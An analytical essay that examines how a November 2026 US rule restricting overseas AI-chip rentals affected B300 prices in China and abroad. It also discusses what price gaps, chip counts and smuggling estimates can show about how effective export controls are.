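Foreign governments can help or obstruct enforcement. BIS said it might impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia has told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply, according to a Financial Times report cited in Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026).

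### Prices in China

The asking price of a B300 server in China was already $2.8 million on 9 November, a week before the announcement. By 25 November it was as high as $3.4 million in Shenzhen, according to Stan. On 3 December, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) cited a South China Morning Post report that put the price at $3 million.

The price had reached about 22 million yuan, or $3.28 million at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, so the $3 million figure is probably too low.

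Server prices are poor evidence that the rule had any effect, because whether the price rose faster than before depends on which figure is used. Between early August and 9 November, the price rose by about 15% a month. A rise from $2.8 million to $3 million in just over three weeks would be slower than that. A rise to 22 million yuan over the same period would be somewhat faster, and a rise to $3.4 million by 25 November would be much faster.

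It is also unclear how many servers were for sale. 方 reports that resellers in Shenzhen said B300s had long been out of stock and that anyone who needed a server immediately had to settle for an H200, H100 or A100. A week earlier, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) had described B300 servers as still on offer in China's grey market. Both accounts could be true if brokers were advertising machines they did not have.

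The rise in rents is more informative, because a renter usually wants the computing and cannot make money by holding a lease until prices rise. According to 方, B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10% from mid-November, as customers who could not buy hardware turned to renting. 方 does not give the rent in yuan, so we cannot tell whether B300s were more expensive to rent in China than abroad before the rule.

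A 10% increase in rental prices would do little to help someone who bought a server at the new price of 22 million yuan. To cover the hardware alone over five years at 80% use, the owner would have to earn about 458,000 yuan for each month of use, or $11.71 per GPU-hour, compared with $9.05 at October's price of 17 million yuan. The owner may have less than five years, because President Trump has said the United States might allow Blackwell sales to China in two to three years, once a newer generation is available. Recovering the price in two years would require charging about $29 per GPU-hour.

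### Prices outside China

An index from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that tracks more than 200 data-centre companies, shows that the hourly rent of a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. The price was still 58% higher than a year earlier. According to Stan, Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, told Bloomberg that Asia-Pacific providers with Chinese customers had excess capacity and were trying to sell it to American buyers.

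Some owners preferred to sell their GPUs. Three people told CNBC that an unusually large number had come onto the market, including thousands of B300s. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, said the rule had directly caused the increase and that one seller had cited it as the reason for selling. According to Stan, the other two told CNBC that the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies.

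SemiAnalysis reported on 4 December that contract prices for the B300 and the GB300, the version that comes in 72-chip racks, fell by 10% in November (金融界, *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系*, 2026). *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (华尔街见闻, 2026) reports that this was the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts.

The table puts these figures next to the less reliable implied prices from EconoTimes.

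| Product and kind of price | Earlier price | Later price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 server in China, asking price | $2.8 million, 9 November | $3–3.4 million, 25 November to 3 December | +7% to +21% |
| B300 rent in China | Not published, mid-November | Not published, early December | Nearly +10% |
| B300 rent, Liquid Compute index | $7.72, end of October | $7.19, 24 November | −7% |
| B300 and GB300 contracts, SemiAnalysis | Not published, October | Not published, November | −10% |
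| B300 rent, implied price | $11.51, 21 November | $10.85, 28 November | −6% |
| B200 rent, implied price | $9.09, 21 November | $9.52, 28 November | +5% |

### How splitting a market moves prices apart

Before the rule, competition from providers abroad limited what providers in China could charge, so higher demand in China would have raised rental prices in both places. Under the rule, Chinese customers have to compete for chips in China, which raises prices there. A provider in Malaysia must cut its price or wait to find other customers. By contrast, a worldwide change in demand or chip costs would normally move prices in both places in the same direction.

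If B300s had rented for the same price in China and abroad at the end of October, the reported changes would have made them 18% more expensive to rent in China on Liquid Compute's figures, or 22% on SemiAnalysis'. That difference would be small compared with the gap in server prices, since a 22-million-yuan server in China costs almost six times the $550,000 one cost in the United States in April.

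The capacity involved is large enough to have affected rents abroad. According to 华尔街见闻, SemiAnalysis estimates that the rule has left landlords looking for new tenants for about 300 megawatts of computing. If each GPU uses 2 kilowatts, including cooling, that is about 150,000 GPUs, nearly three times as many as in the named Chinese leases in Japan, Australia, Indonesia and Malaysia combined.

SemiAnalysis also estimated that $12.58 billion in business was delayed or cancelled. Spread over 150,000 GPUs and three years, that comes to $3.19 per GPU-hour, close to the $3.09 that Tencent reportedly agreed to pay in Osaka. The two estimates are roughly consistent, though they may not cover the same contracts.

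Even so, 150,000 GPUs is only 3% to 4% of the four to five million that Nvidia said it would make in 2025. It could move prices because so few chips were available on short terms that a provider with 5,000 B300s suddenly free to rent out was a large supplier. For most of 2026, large AI developers and hyperscalers had taken nearly all new capacity on contracts of up to five years, and few contracts of under three years were traded, according to 华尔街见闻.

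The small rise in Chinese rents is harder to explain. If the tenants of 150,000 foreign GPUs had all looked for replacements in China, rents for the few B300s there should have risen by much more than 10%. They probably rose so little mainly because the 90-day period lets tenants keep their foreign clusters until February while the landlords apply for licences. Some tenants may also replace a foreign B300 with chips that are easier to get in China, or move only their most urgent work.

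### Other explanations

Nvidia's 51% requirement came before the rule and could have had the same effects. A GPU rental company that had to limit its Chinese business would have looked for other customers in early November whatever BIS did. Liquid Compute's figures start at the end of October and SemiAnalysis' cover the whole month, so neither can be used to separate the effects of the two requirements. It would therefore be wrong to attribute all of the price change to the rule, though the case that the market was splitting is no weaker. Daily B300 prices from 7 to 19 November might show how much of the fall came before the announcement.

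New supply is a more serious alternative explanation for the fall in prices, at least outside China. SemiAnalysis considers it the main reason contract prices fell and does not think demand has weakened. Nvidia is working with Firmus, Sharon AI and other partners to bring more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to rent some of it out on short terms. The 300 megawatts released by the rule is a third of the released and new capacity combined if SpaceX is excluded, and about 8% if it is included. Buyers could already negotiate for up to 20,000 GB300s from February 2027, which would tend to lower prices in November even if no Chinese tenant had left.

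New supply outside China does not explain why rents rose inside it, however. Another possible cause is that Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China, as it told investors on 17 November. Customers who had been expecting H200s would have needed to rent chips instead, and some might have chosen B300s. Nvidia's announcement came a day after BIS published its rule, so an increase "since mid-November" could reflect either the rule or the halt in shipments.

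The rule's restrictions on shipments to Southeast Asia may also have affected China more than its restrictions on remote access. Grey-market servers often pass through third countries, and Nvidia had reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries by late November, according to Stan. With fewer servers to smuggle, purchase prices in Shenzhen would rise first, followed by rents as would-be buyers turned to renting. 方 describes the same order of events.

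Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX both rents out GPUs and rents them from others, offered a different explanation for the SemiAnalysis figures. He said rents were still rising steeply for large clusters with fast networks and had fallen only for clusters of under about 5,000 GPUs with less demanding networks. If so, the average could have fallen simply because more small clusters were rented in November. But SemiAnalysis found lower prices for most of the contracts it tracks, which a change in the mix of cluster sizes would not cause. SpaceX has 3 gigawatts to rent out and benefits if customers believe large clusters are scarce, although it was also urgently looking for GB300s to run its own model, Grok.

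Cluster size could still help explain which landlords had trouble. A 10,000-GPU cluster rented by a Chinese tenant in one building should attract an American AI developer, while the owner of a 1,000-GPU site in Malaysia might struggle to find a replacement tenant. If so, small landlords with Chinese customers would have to cut prices the most.

Speculation probably explains more of the server price than of the rents. By October, restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty salon owners had started trading B300s, 财经杂志 reports. Traders could push the price up by buying or holding back servers because they expect a shortage. News of tighter US rules would encourage that, even if the number of servers reaching China had not yet changed. Commissions would have added little to the price. One broker expected about 33,500 yuan per server, or 0.2% of the October price, so even ten brokers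 on the same terms would have added only 2%.

The most basic difficulty is the short period. EconoTimes's implied B300 price moved almost 6% in one week, nearly as much as Liquid Compute's fell in a month. The implied prices of the H100, H200 and B200 all rose that week. Chinese companies rented many B200s abroad, so if the capacity they released were the main influence on prices, B200 rents should have fallen too. The Taiwanese newspaper China Times also reported that delivery times for newly ordered B300s had reached 26 to 40 weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a general glut.

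B300 rental prices outside China could therefore have fallen without the rule, though probably not by as much. The rise in China is better evidence that the two markets have split, but it comes from a single newspaper's figure covering about two weeks. A stronger test will come after 17 February 2027, when providers without a licence are supposed to stop serving their large Chinese customers. If prices in China are still only 10% higher a month or two later, BIS granted many licences, customers found other chips, or the rentals continued without permission.

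## What can a price gap prove about export controls?

A lasting gap between Chinese and foreign prices is good evidence that something stops chips from moving to the buyers who would pay most for them. The gap cannot show by itself how many chips the controls keep out, because Chinese prices also depend on demand in China, smuggling and whether Chinese users can rent chips abroad. Economists have had the same difficulty with textile quotas and sanctions on Russia, where prices and quantities sometimes gave conflicting evidence.

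### How a limit on chips creates a gap

If anyone could move GPUs freely, prices in China and abroad would stay close together. A trader who saw a higher price in China would buy abroad and sell there until the difference no longer covered the cost of the move. The price in China therefore stays within a band:

price abroad − cost of moving a chip out ≤ price in China ≤ price abroad + cost of moving a chip in

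Shipping a server costs little compared with its price, so without export controls, prices in China could differ only slightly from prices abroad. Controls let Chinese prices rise further above foreign ones because bringing chips in is risky. Chinese prices can also fall further below foreign ones because servers without papers or a warranty are hard to sell abroad. Between these limits, the price depends on how many chips China has and how much customers there want them.

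An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a GPU rents for $3 an hour abroad, and Chinese demand follows

P = 12 − 0.09Q

where P is the hourly rent in dollars and Q is the number of GPUs that customers rent, in thousands. At $3, they rent 100,000. If controls limit the supply to 60,000, owners can charge 12 − 0.09 × 60 = $6.60. The gap of $3.60 measures how much more one extra GPU-hour would be worth to a Chinese customer than it costs abroad.

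Three-quarters of what renters lose from that gap stays in China, because it goes to the owners of the GPUs. Renters pay these owners an extra $3.60 an hour on each of 60,000 GPUs, or $216,000 an hour. They lose another ½ × 40,000 × $3.60, or $72,000 an hour, from going without the other 40,000 GPUs.

### One price, several possible causes

The next table changes one or two things at a time. The price abroad is always $3, and the legal supply is 60,000 GPUs in every row except the first.

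| Situation | Demand | GPUs in use in China | Price in China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | P = 12 − 0.09Q | 100,000 | $3.00 | 0 |
| Limit, no smuggling | P = 12 − 0.09Q | 60,000 | $6.60 | +$3.60 |
| Limit, weaker demand | P = 8 − 0.09Q | 60,000 | $2.60 | −$0.40 |
| Limit, smuggling adds $1.50 an hour | P = 12 − 0.09Q | 83,000 | $4.50 | +$1.50 |
| Limit, smuggling adds $3.00 an hour | P = 12 − 0.09Q | 67,000 | $6.00 | +$3.00 |
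| Limit, smuggling adds $1.50 an hour, stronger demand | P = 15 − 0.09Q | 117,000 | $4.50 | +$1.50 |

With weaker demand, Chinese customers would want only about 56,000 GPUs at the foreign price. China already has 60,000 and cannot easily export the surplus, so the rent falls to $2.60 without any smuggling. The 2024 discount was therefore compatible with either tight or leaky controls.

When smuggling is possible, the price stops rising once it covers the smugglers' costs. At $4.50, smugglers bring in another 23,000 GPUs, and the gap reflects the difficulty of smuggling rather than the size of the shortage. If demand then grows, the number of smuggled GPUs rises from 23,000 to 57,000 while the price stays the same. In reality, smugglers' costs would probably go up as they turned to riskier routes, so the price would rise somewhat.

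Part of the $1.50 may be profit. *Who's getting globalized?*, a working paper on prices in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, separates what intermediaries spend on moving goods from the mark-up they add because they have little competition. It uses price gaps only between places that trade with each other. Where no goods move, the gap shows only that moving them would cost at least that much. If Shenzhen dealers really had no B300s left in November 2026, their asking prices had the same limitation.

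A rising price is just as ambiguous. OODA Loop noted that B300 prices doubled in early 2026 amid both a crackdown on smuggling and strong demand. In the example, a rise from $4.50 to $6.00 could come from a crackdown that doubles the cost of smuggling and cuts Chinese use by 16,000 GPUs, from 83,000 to 67,000. It could also come from growing demand while the number of GPUs stays at 83,000.

B300 prices can also rise because the alternatives run short. On 9 November, Downing described shortages in both of China's other routes to Nvidia computing: renting abroad and buying cards that comply with the rules. Customers who lose either route may bid up the price of B300s, even if smugglers bring in as many as before.

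Part of a price gap may have causes other than American export controls. Beijing's import limits and Chinese value-added tax can widen it. Even with no controls involved, list prices in Tokyo and Virginia, or two indices for the same chip, can differ by more than a quarter. A Chinese rental price 10% or 20% above a foreign one therefore can't be attributed to the controls without much better data. These other factors are not enough to explain a Chinese server price several times the American one.

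### How many chips are missing?

Estimating the number of missing chips from a price gap requires knowing how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose the Chinese price is $6.60, and consider three demand curves on which customers would rent 100,000 GPUs at $3. If the price rises by 9 cents for every thousand GPUs removed, as in the example, 40,000 are missing. If it rises by 36 cents, because customers badly need the chips, only 10,000 are missing. If it rises by 4.5 cents, 80,000 are missing.

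Economists usually describe this response as an elasticity, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity e is the same at every price, then

share of GPUs missing = 1 − (price in China ÷ price abroad)^(−e)

| Price in China compared with abroad | e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 4% | 9% | 17% | 31% |
| 2 times | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |
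| 6 times | 30% | 59% | 83% | 97% |

The highest asking prices for a B300 server in November were about six times the American price. Even if buyers paid that much, Chinese companies could have been missing anywhere from less than a third to nearly all of the B300s they wanted, depending on how strongly demand responds to price. Estimating that response, the elasticity of demand, would require a change in supply while demand stayed constant, and Chinese demand for AI computing did not stay constant in 2026.

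A further problem is that the foreign price would itself rise if the controls disappeared. China is a large customer, and if its companies could buy freely, their demand would push the world price up. Suppose it rose from $3 to $4 in the example. Chinese customers would then rent about 89,000 GPUs instead of 100,000, so the limit of 60,000 would be keeping out 29,000 rather than 40,000. This matters most when chips are scarce everywhere, as they were for most of 2026.

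### Renting abroad narrows the gap at home

Now suppose Chinese companies can move work that needs 30,000 GPUs to data centres in Malaysia or Japan at no extra cost. They still have 60,000 GPUs at home, so they use 90,000 in all, and the price in China falls to 12 − 0.09 × 90 = $3.90. The gap shrinks from $3.60 to $0.90, although no extra chips have entered the country.

In this case the small gap would fairly reflect how little the controls limit Chinese computing, which is only 10% below the unrestricted amount, but it would be misleading about how well they keep chips out of China. If the United States then closes the foreign route and the tenants find no replacement, the rent in China returns to $6.60 and total use falls to 60,000. B300 rents split in the same direction in November 2026, but the reported movements were far smaller and had other possible causes.

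A customer whose data must stay in China benefits from machines abroad only when other companies move their work there and free up machines in China. Even then, the customer may pay far more than the general rent for one of the few B300s in the country. The purchase price of a server in Shenzhen is therefore a better measure than rents of how hard it is to get that server into China, but rents better reflect how hard it is for Chinese companies to get computing power.

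### Failure, success or a push towards Chinese chips

*Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a paper on hardware export controls, calls them "leaky proxies" for control over the AI software that Washington wants to keep from the Chinese military. It argues that Chinese companies can stockpile chips before each new rule and then buy products designed to fall just below the new threshold, so tightening the rules restarts the cycle. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* presented the 2024 discount as a sign that the chips were reaching China.

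Open sales in 2025 made the case stronger. More than $1 billion of high-end Nvidia chips reportedly reached China in three months, and DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* describes sellers promoting B200s on social media with testing and after-sales service. It is reasonable to ask what the ban achieves if a buyer can order a banned server with a service plan. But at an assumed $500,000 per server, $1 billion buys 2,000 servers, or 16,000 GPUs, which is between 1% and 2% of Nvidia's output over three months if it makes four to five million GPUs a year. Even if one server is easy to buy, a large developer may not be able to get 100,000 chips. In the invented example, smuggling that anyone can use still leaves China with 17% fewer GPUs at a 50% higher price.

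The opposite inference, that high prices mean restrictions are working, appears most clearly in research on Russia. Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, found that Russia paid more, often much more, for sanctioned goods, even when buying from countries that had imposed no sanctions, and concluded that the sanctions limited Russia's access. Applied to chips, the argument is that the buyer in the September contract would not have agreed to pay $1.36 million before tax for a B300 server if cheaper ones had been easy to find. This strongly suggests that the buyer faced a real obstacle, but it is weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because a few desperate or speculative buyers can set the price in a small market.

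McGuire thinks the chip controls are working, but bases this view on production rather than prices. McGuire argues that, even under generous assumptions about its output, Huawei would make only about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this gap is widening. Even a collapse in grey-market prices would not change that comparison.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia calls the controls a failure because they force Chinese companies to innovate when they could be building on American hardware. He does not blame smuggling, and Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Nvidia would gain from looser rules, but people without its commercial interest had made a similar argument. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that cutting off chips gives China a stronger economic reason to build a supply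 chain free of American technology. According to the paper, this would probably be extremely difficult, but success would leave the United States with less power to govern AI through hardware.

Recent spending plans lend Huang's view some support. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to shift their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report that 方 cites. McGuire would reply that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet their demand. Beijing also kept pursuing self-sufficiency when Washington offered H200s, so American restrictions are probably not the only cause of that drive.

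Prices cannot easily settle the argument about substitutes. Suppose Huawei machines could do the same work for $4 an hour and were plentiful. No Chinese customer would pay $6.60 for Nvidia's, so the price would fall to $4. Customers would be using 60,000 Nvidia GPUs and the equivalent of 29,000 more from Huawei. Someone looking only at the Nvidia price might mistake the drop for leakage. A high Nvidia price also makes it profitable to develop a Chinese alternative, so the controls could be restricting Chinese developers now while helping Huawei become a serious competitor later.

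Plentiful substitutes do not seem to be holding prices down so far. Huawei's newest cards and controlled Nvidia servers both became more expensive in 2026, partly because of memory costs. The value of the controls still depends on how much a few years' delay matters compared with stronger competition afterwards. The Institute for Security and Technology considers Washington's desired end state and how to measure success to be open questions.

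### The same inference in textiles and in Russia

The cleanest test of the theory that limiting quantity raises prices comes from clothing. For decades the United States used quotas to limit the quantity of textile imports, such as the number of cotton dresses. Nearly all the remaining quotas ended on 1 January 2005. In *Testing the Theory of Trade Policy*, Harrigan and Barrows (2006) compared Chinese goods whose imports had reached their quota limits with goods whose imports had not. Prices of the first group fell by 38% in 2005, while prices of the second hardly changed. The quotas had therefore kept the first group's prices about 60% above their 2005 level.

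The theory passes this test, but the conditions were unusually good. Everyone knew years ahead when the quotas would end. Customs records gave both values and quantities, and similar goods without tight quotas served as a comparison. Harrigan and Barrows could also identify binding quotas without looking at prices, by counting a quota as binding if importers had used at least 90% of it. The nearest equivalent for GPUs is probably the share of machines in use. Most GPUs in Chinese data centres stood idle in 2024, so the limit on new ones could hardly have been binding for ordinary customers, though it may have been for a developer who needed 10,000 in one place.

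Even with those records, the estimated cost of the quotas to American consumers in 2004 ranged from $6.9 billion to $16.4 billion. Harrigan and Barrows also note that economists can convert a quota into an equivalent tariff only in the simplest cases. Dealers' quotes are unlikely to give a more exact answer.

Average prices can mislead because they also depend on which models are traded. A limit on the number of items favours expensive ones, because each item takes up the same space in the quota. Smuggling can have the same effect. If getting any server into China costs $100,000, that adds 18% to the price of a $550,000 B300 server but doubles the price of a $100,000 server with older chips. Smugglers will prefer the B300, and the average price of a smuggled GPU will rise even if no model has become more expensive. Only comparisons of the same model avoid this problem.

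Sanctions on Russia resemble chip controls more closely, because the sellers' governments imposed them and intermediaries found ways around them. The price evidence is mixed. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) covers 50 types of goods that matter for weapons production. In 2025 Russia paid China about 300% more for these goods than China's other customers did. Across all suppliers, Russia paid less than 50% above the world price for most of the war. These figures can both be right because they use different benchmarks, just as the B300 multiple depends on which American price one chooses. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, before the full-scale invasion, so sanctions did not cause all of the later premium.

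Total Russian imports of these goods fell by more than half in value, which fits the view that a high premium shows success. But Russia paid a premium of nearly 300% on Chinese computer-controlled machine tools in 2025, and machine tools were the only group of these goods that it imported more of than before the controls. Ball bearings also fit the view poorly, because their price doubled with a fairly small loss of supply. Between 2021 and 2024, the value of Chinese exports to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, according to Fortune (2025).

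Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, found that Russia's import prices jumped by 15.7% in a single quarter of 2022. But countries outside the sanctions fully replaced the lost imports for two-thirds of strategic products. High prices in these cases show that the sanctions were costly to Russia, but they are weak evidence that it went without the goods.

Customs quantities give a clearer answer than prices do. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, found three effects of sanctions on Russia that no price series could have measured. Russian imports of the banned goods from the countries that had banned them fell by 55% compared with other imports. Imports of sanctioned products from all suppliers fell by 27% through 2023, so other routes had replaced about half of what was lost. Russian firms that had depended on the banned imports lost 14% of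 their output.

GPU prices are easier to compare across regions than the prices of most goods in these studies, because a B300 in Shenzhen is physically the same chip as one in Virginia, while a customs category such as "processors" mixes thousands of products. However, nobody publishes customs data for smuggled servers.

### What a better study would need

A useful price comparison would match deals by chip, memory, network, cluster size, contract length, tax and support. It would use completed transactions, because sellers can advertise any price for servers they do not have. A few dozen matched deals would be better evidence than hundreds of advertisements that repeat one another. Filings like Datasection's, signed contracts and court records from smuggling cases could supply some of these deals.

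The study would also need prices from before and after a change in the rules, and a similar chip that the change did not affect. Egorov and colleagues could make this kind of comparison well because 35 countries banned different products at different times. American rules have also changed the status of different chips on different dates, so researchers could make a similar comparison on a smaller scale.

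| Date | What changed | Possible comparison inside China | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | A800 and H800 newly restricted | A100 and H100, already restricted | Buyers may have stocked up beforehand |
| April 2025 | H20 newly restricted | A800 and H800 | DeepSeek's success had just raised demand for H20s |
| January 2026 | H200 exports opened to licensing | B200 and B300, still restricted | Beijing blocked most H200 imports |
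| November 2026 | Large rentals abroad restricted | RTX Pro 5500, a permitted card | Nvidia had already limited its partners' Chinese business |

Suppose the price of a newly restricted chip rises by 20% in China and 5% abroad, while the price of a comparison chip rises by 8% in China and 3% abroad. The restricted chip's price gap has widened by 15 percentage points and the comparison chip's by 5, so the estimated effect of the rule is 10 points. This estimate is probably too low, because customers who cannot get the restricted chip will turn to the comparison chip and raise its price too. Egorov and colleagues faced a similar problem because Russia turned to friendly suppliers, so they left those suppliers out of their main comparison.

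Prices would be far more informative alongside even a rough count of the chips reaching Chinese users. If the Chinese price rises while that count falls, tighter supply is the likely cause. If both rise, supply is growing despite the controls, but demand is growing faster.

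## Do chip counts and the behaviour of Chinese developers agree with the prices?

The fullest count of the chips Chinese companies can use, from spring 2026, is equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s. That was 14% of the world's AI computing power, and more than a third of this Chinese share was located outside China. The count is consistent with a rental market in which Chinese companies wanted more computing power but could get enough, at home or abroad, to keep rents in China close to those elsewhere. It is harder to reconcile with a B300 server costing six times the American price.

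### How much computing power China has

Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and an H20 as 0.15.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources of computing power. The figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips come mostly from company sales. For smuggled chips and foreign rentals, the analyst Aqib Zakaria set a plausible range for each unknown, such as the size of a cluster in Malaysia. He then had a computer repeatedly draw random values from those ranges.

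| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the world's 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2.3% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 4.5% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 2.3% |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 5.1% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 14% |

Other published shares are lower, mainly because they leave out some of these rows. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, counting only legally obtained Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. The same items in ChinaTalk's count come to 5.8%. Epoch AI's later *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 had ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States.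 ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China is 9%. The two sources are not fully independent, because Zakaria took many of the sales figures for ChinaTalk's count from Epoch AI.

The customs method works because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as 蕃新聞's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026) explains. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. If those chips supply 10% of the total computing power, the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

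H100-equivalents understate what some of these chips can do. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100s. Measured by memory bandwidth, they would count as 1.8 million. China's chip shortage is therefore much worse for training models than for running them.

ChinaTalk also published an estimate based on the computing needed to train and run China's models. It too came to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the two analysts compared results only after finishing. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the second estimate assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. If the true share were 10%, the same computing would require 5.6 million H100-equivalents, and at 30% it would require 1.9 million.

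Nvidia's past sales give a rough estimate of how much computing power China would have without the controls. McGuire notes that Nvidia used to earn 20% to 25% of its revenue in China. If Chinese companies still took that share of the world's computing power, they would have 40% to 75% more than ChinaTalk's total, and 2 to 2.5 times Epoch's 10% figure for computing power inside China. The comparison is crude because American cloud companies might have outspent Chinese ones even without the controls, and Epoch found that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A low chip count can reflect weak demand as well as limited supply, so it should be read together with prices.

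These shares also go out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole world had when ChinaTalk made its count. To keep a 14% share, Chinese companies would have to add over 3 million in one year. Epoch expects Huawei to make 880,000, and only about 40,000 licensed H200s had reached the mainland by November, according to estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). China's share has therefore probably fallen, unless overseas rentals grew enormously before the new US rule.

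### Computing power rented abroad

The largest row in ChinaTalk's table is the least certain. The named leases in Japan, Australia, Indonesia and Malaysia cover about 53,000 Blackwell chips, or 130,000 H100-equivalents, which is an eighth of ChinaTalk's estimate. The rest comes from less well-documented projects, above all a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Malaysia, and from a multiplier to account for unreported rentals. Zakaria asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say.

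SemiAnalysis estimates that roughly 150,000 GPUs lost their tenants under the November rule. If all of them are Blackwells, they equal 375,000 H100-equivalents. This partial check makes a total of several hundred thousand quite believable, but a million remains an extrapolation.

Network delay hardly affects training, though Zakaria cites it as a reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs. Limits on exporting data are a more serious obstacle, as is the fact that the chips are spread among many rental providers.

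### Diverted chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the computing power inside the country.

Epoch estimated the total in two ways and blended the results. The first method starts from indictments and news investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Epoch discounts this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scales it up for undetected cases to get about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell, which gives about 700,000.

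The first method depends most on the detection rate, which is the share of diverted computing power that investigators have found. Epoch assumes a central value of 25%, within a range of 10% to 80%. It bases the 25% partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch estimated 169,000 for the same year. But the three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk used the CNAS estimate for 2024 and Epoch used CNAS's assumptions about how much each vendor sells.

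Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions: the Supermicro prosecution and Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rented chips to Alibaba. Nvidia's audit in late 2025 failed to find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But Grunewald reports that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Without Megaspeed, the alleged total falls from about 282,000 to 171,000.

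Newer evidence points the other way. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that one intermediary helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, half of Epoch's central estimate for all smugglers. Epoch's estimate may already include some of these chips. Nanos and colleagues wrote in December 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At 1.6 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, that would be over 900,000 H100s, or the computing power of even more H100s if many of the chips were Blackwells.

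Trade records also suggest that AI chips may be smuggled into China through Malaysia. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, and not all servers contain AI chips, but a sixfold difference is large.

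### What the C4ADS study counted

C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual purchases instead of estimating a total. It read Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips (*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, September 2026). It valued the chips at 11,942,350 yuan ($1.7 million), or about 213,000 yuan ($30,000) each.

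The average is hard to compare with market prices because it depends heavily on the mix of chips. In late 2025 an A100 server cost about 25,000 yuan per GPU and a B300 server about 500,000. One of the buyers, the government institute CAICT, whose demand figures Chinese articles repeat, bought four A100s.

C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through third countries between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, a little less than the price of one eight-GPU H100 server. If each shipment contained eight GPUs, the shipments and the university purchases together total about 450 chips, or 0.1% of Epoch's estimate for all smuggling.

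Such counts are minimums because the contracts cover just over six months and C4ADS counted only chips that a document named. Buyers often include GPUs in large orders for other equipment, and private companies do not publish their contracts. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) also treat their data on Chinese computing as a lower bound, because it includes only verified systems.

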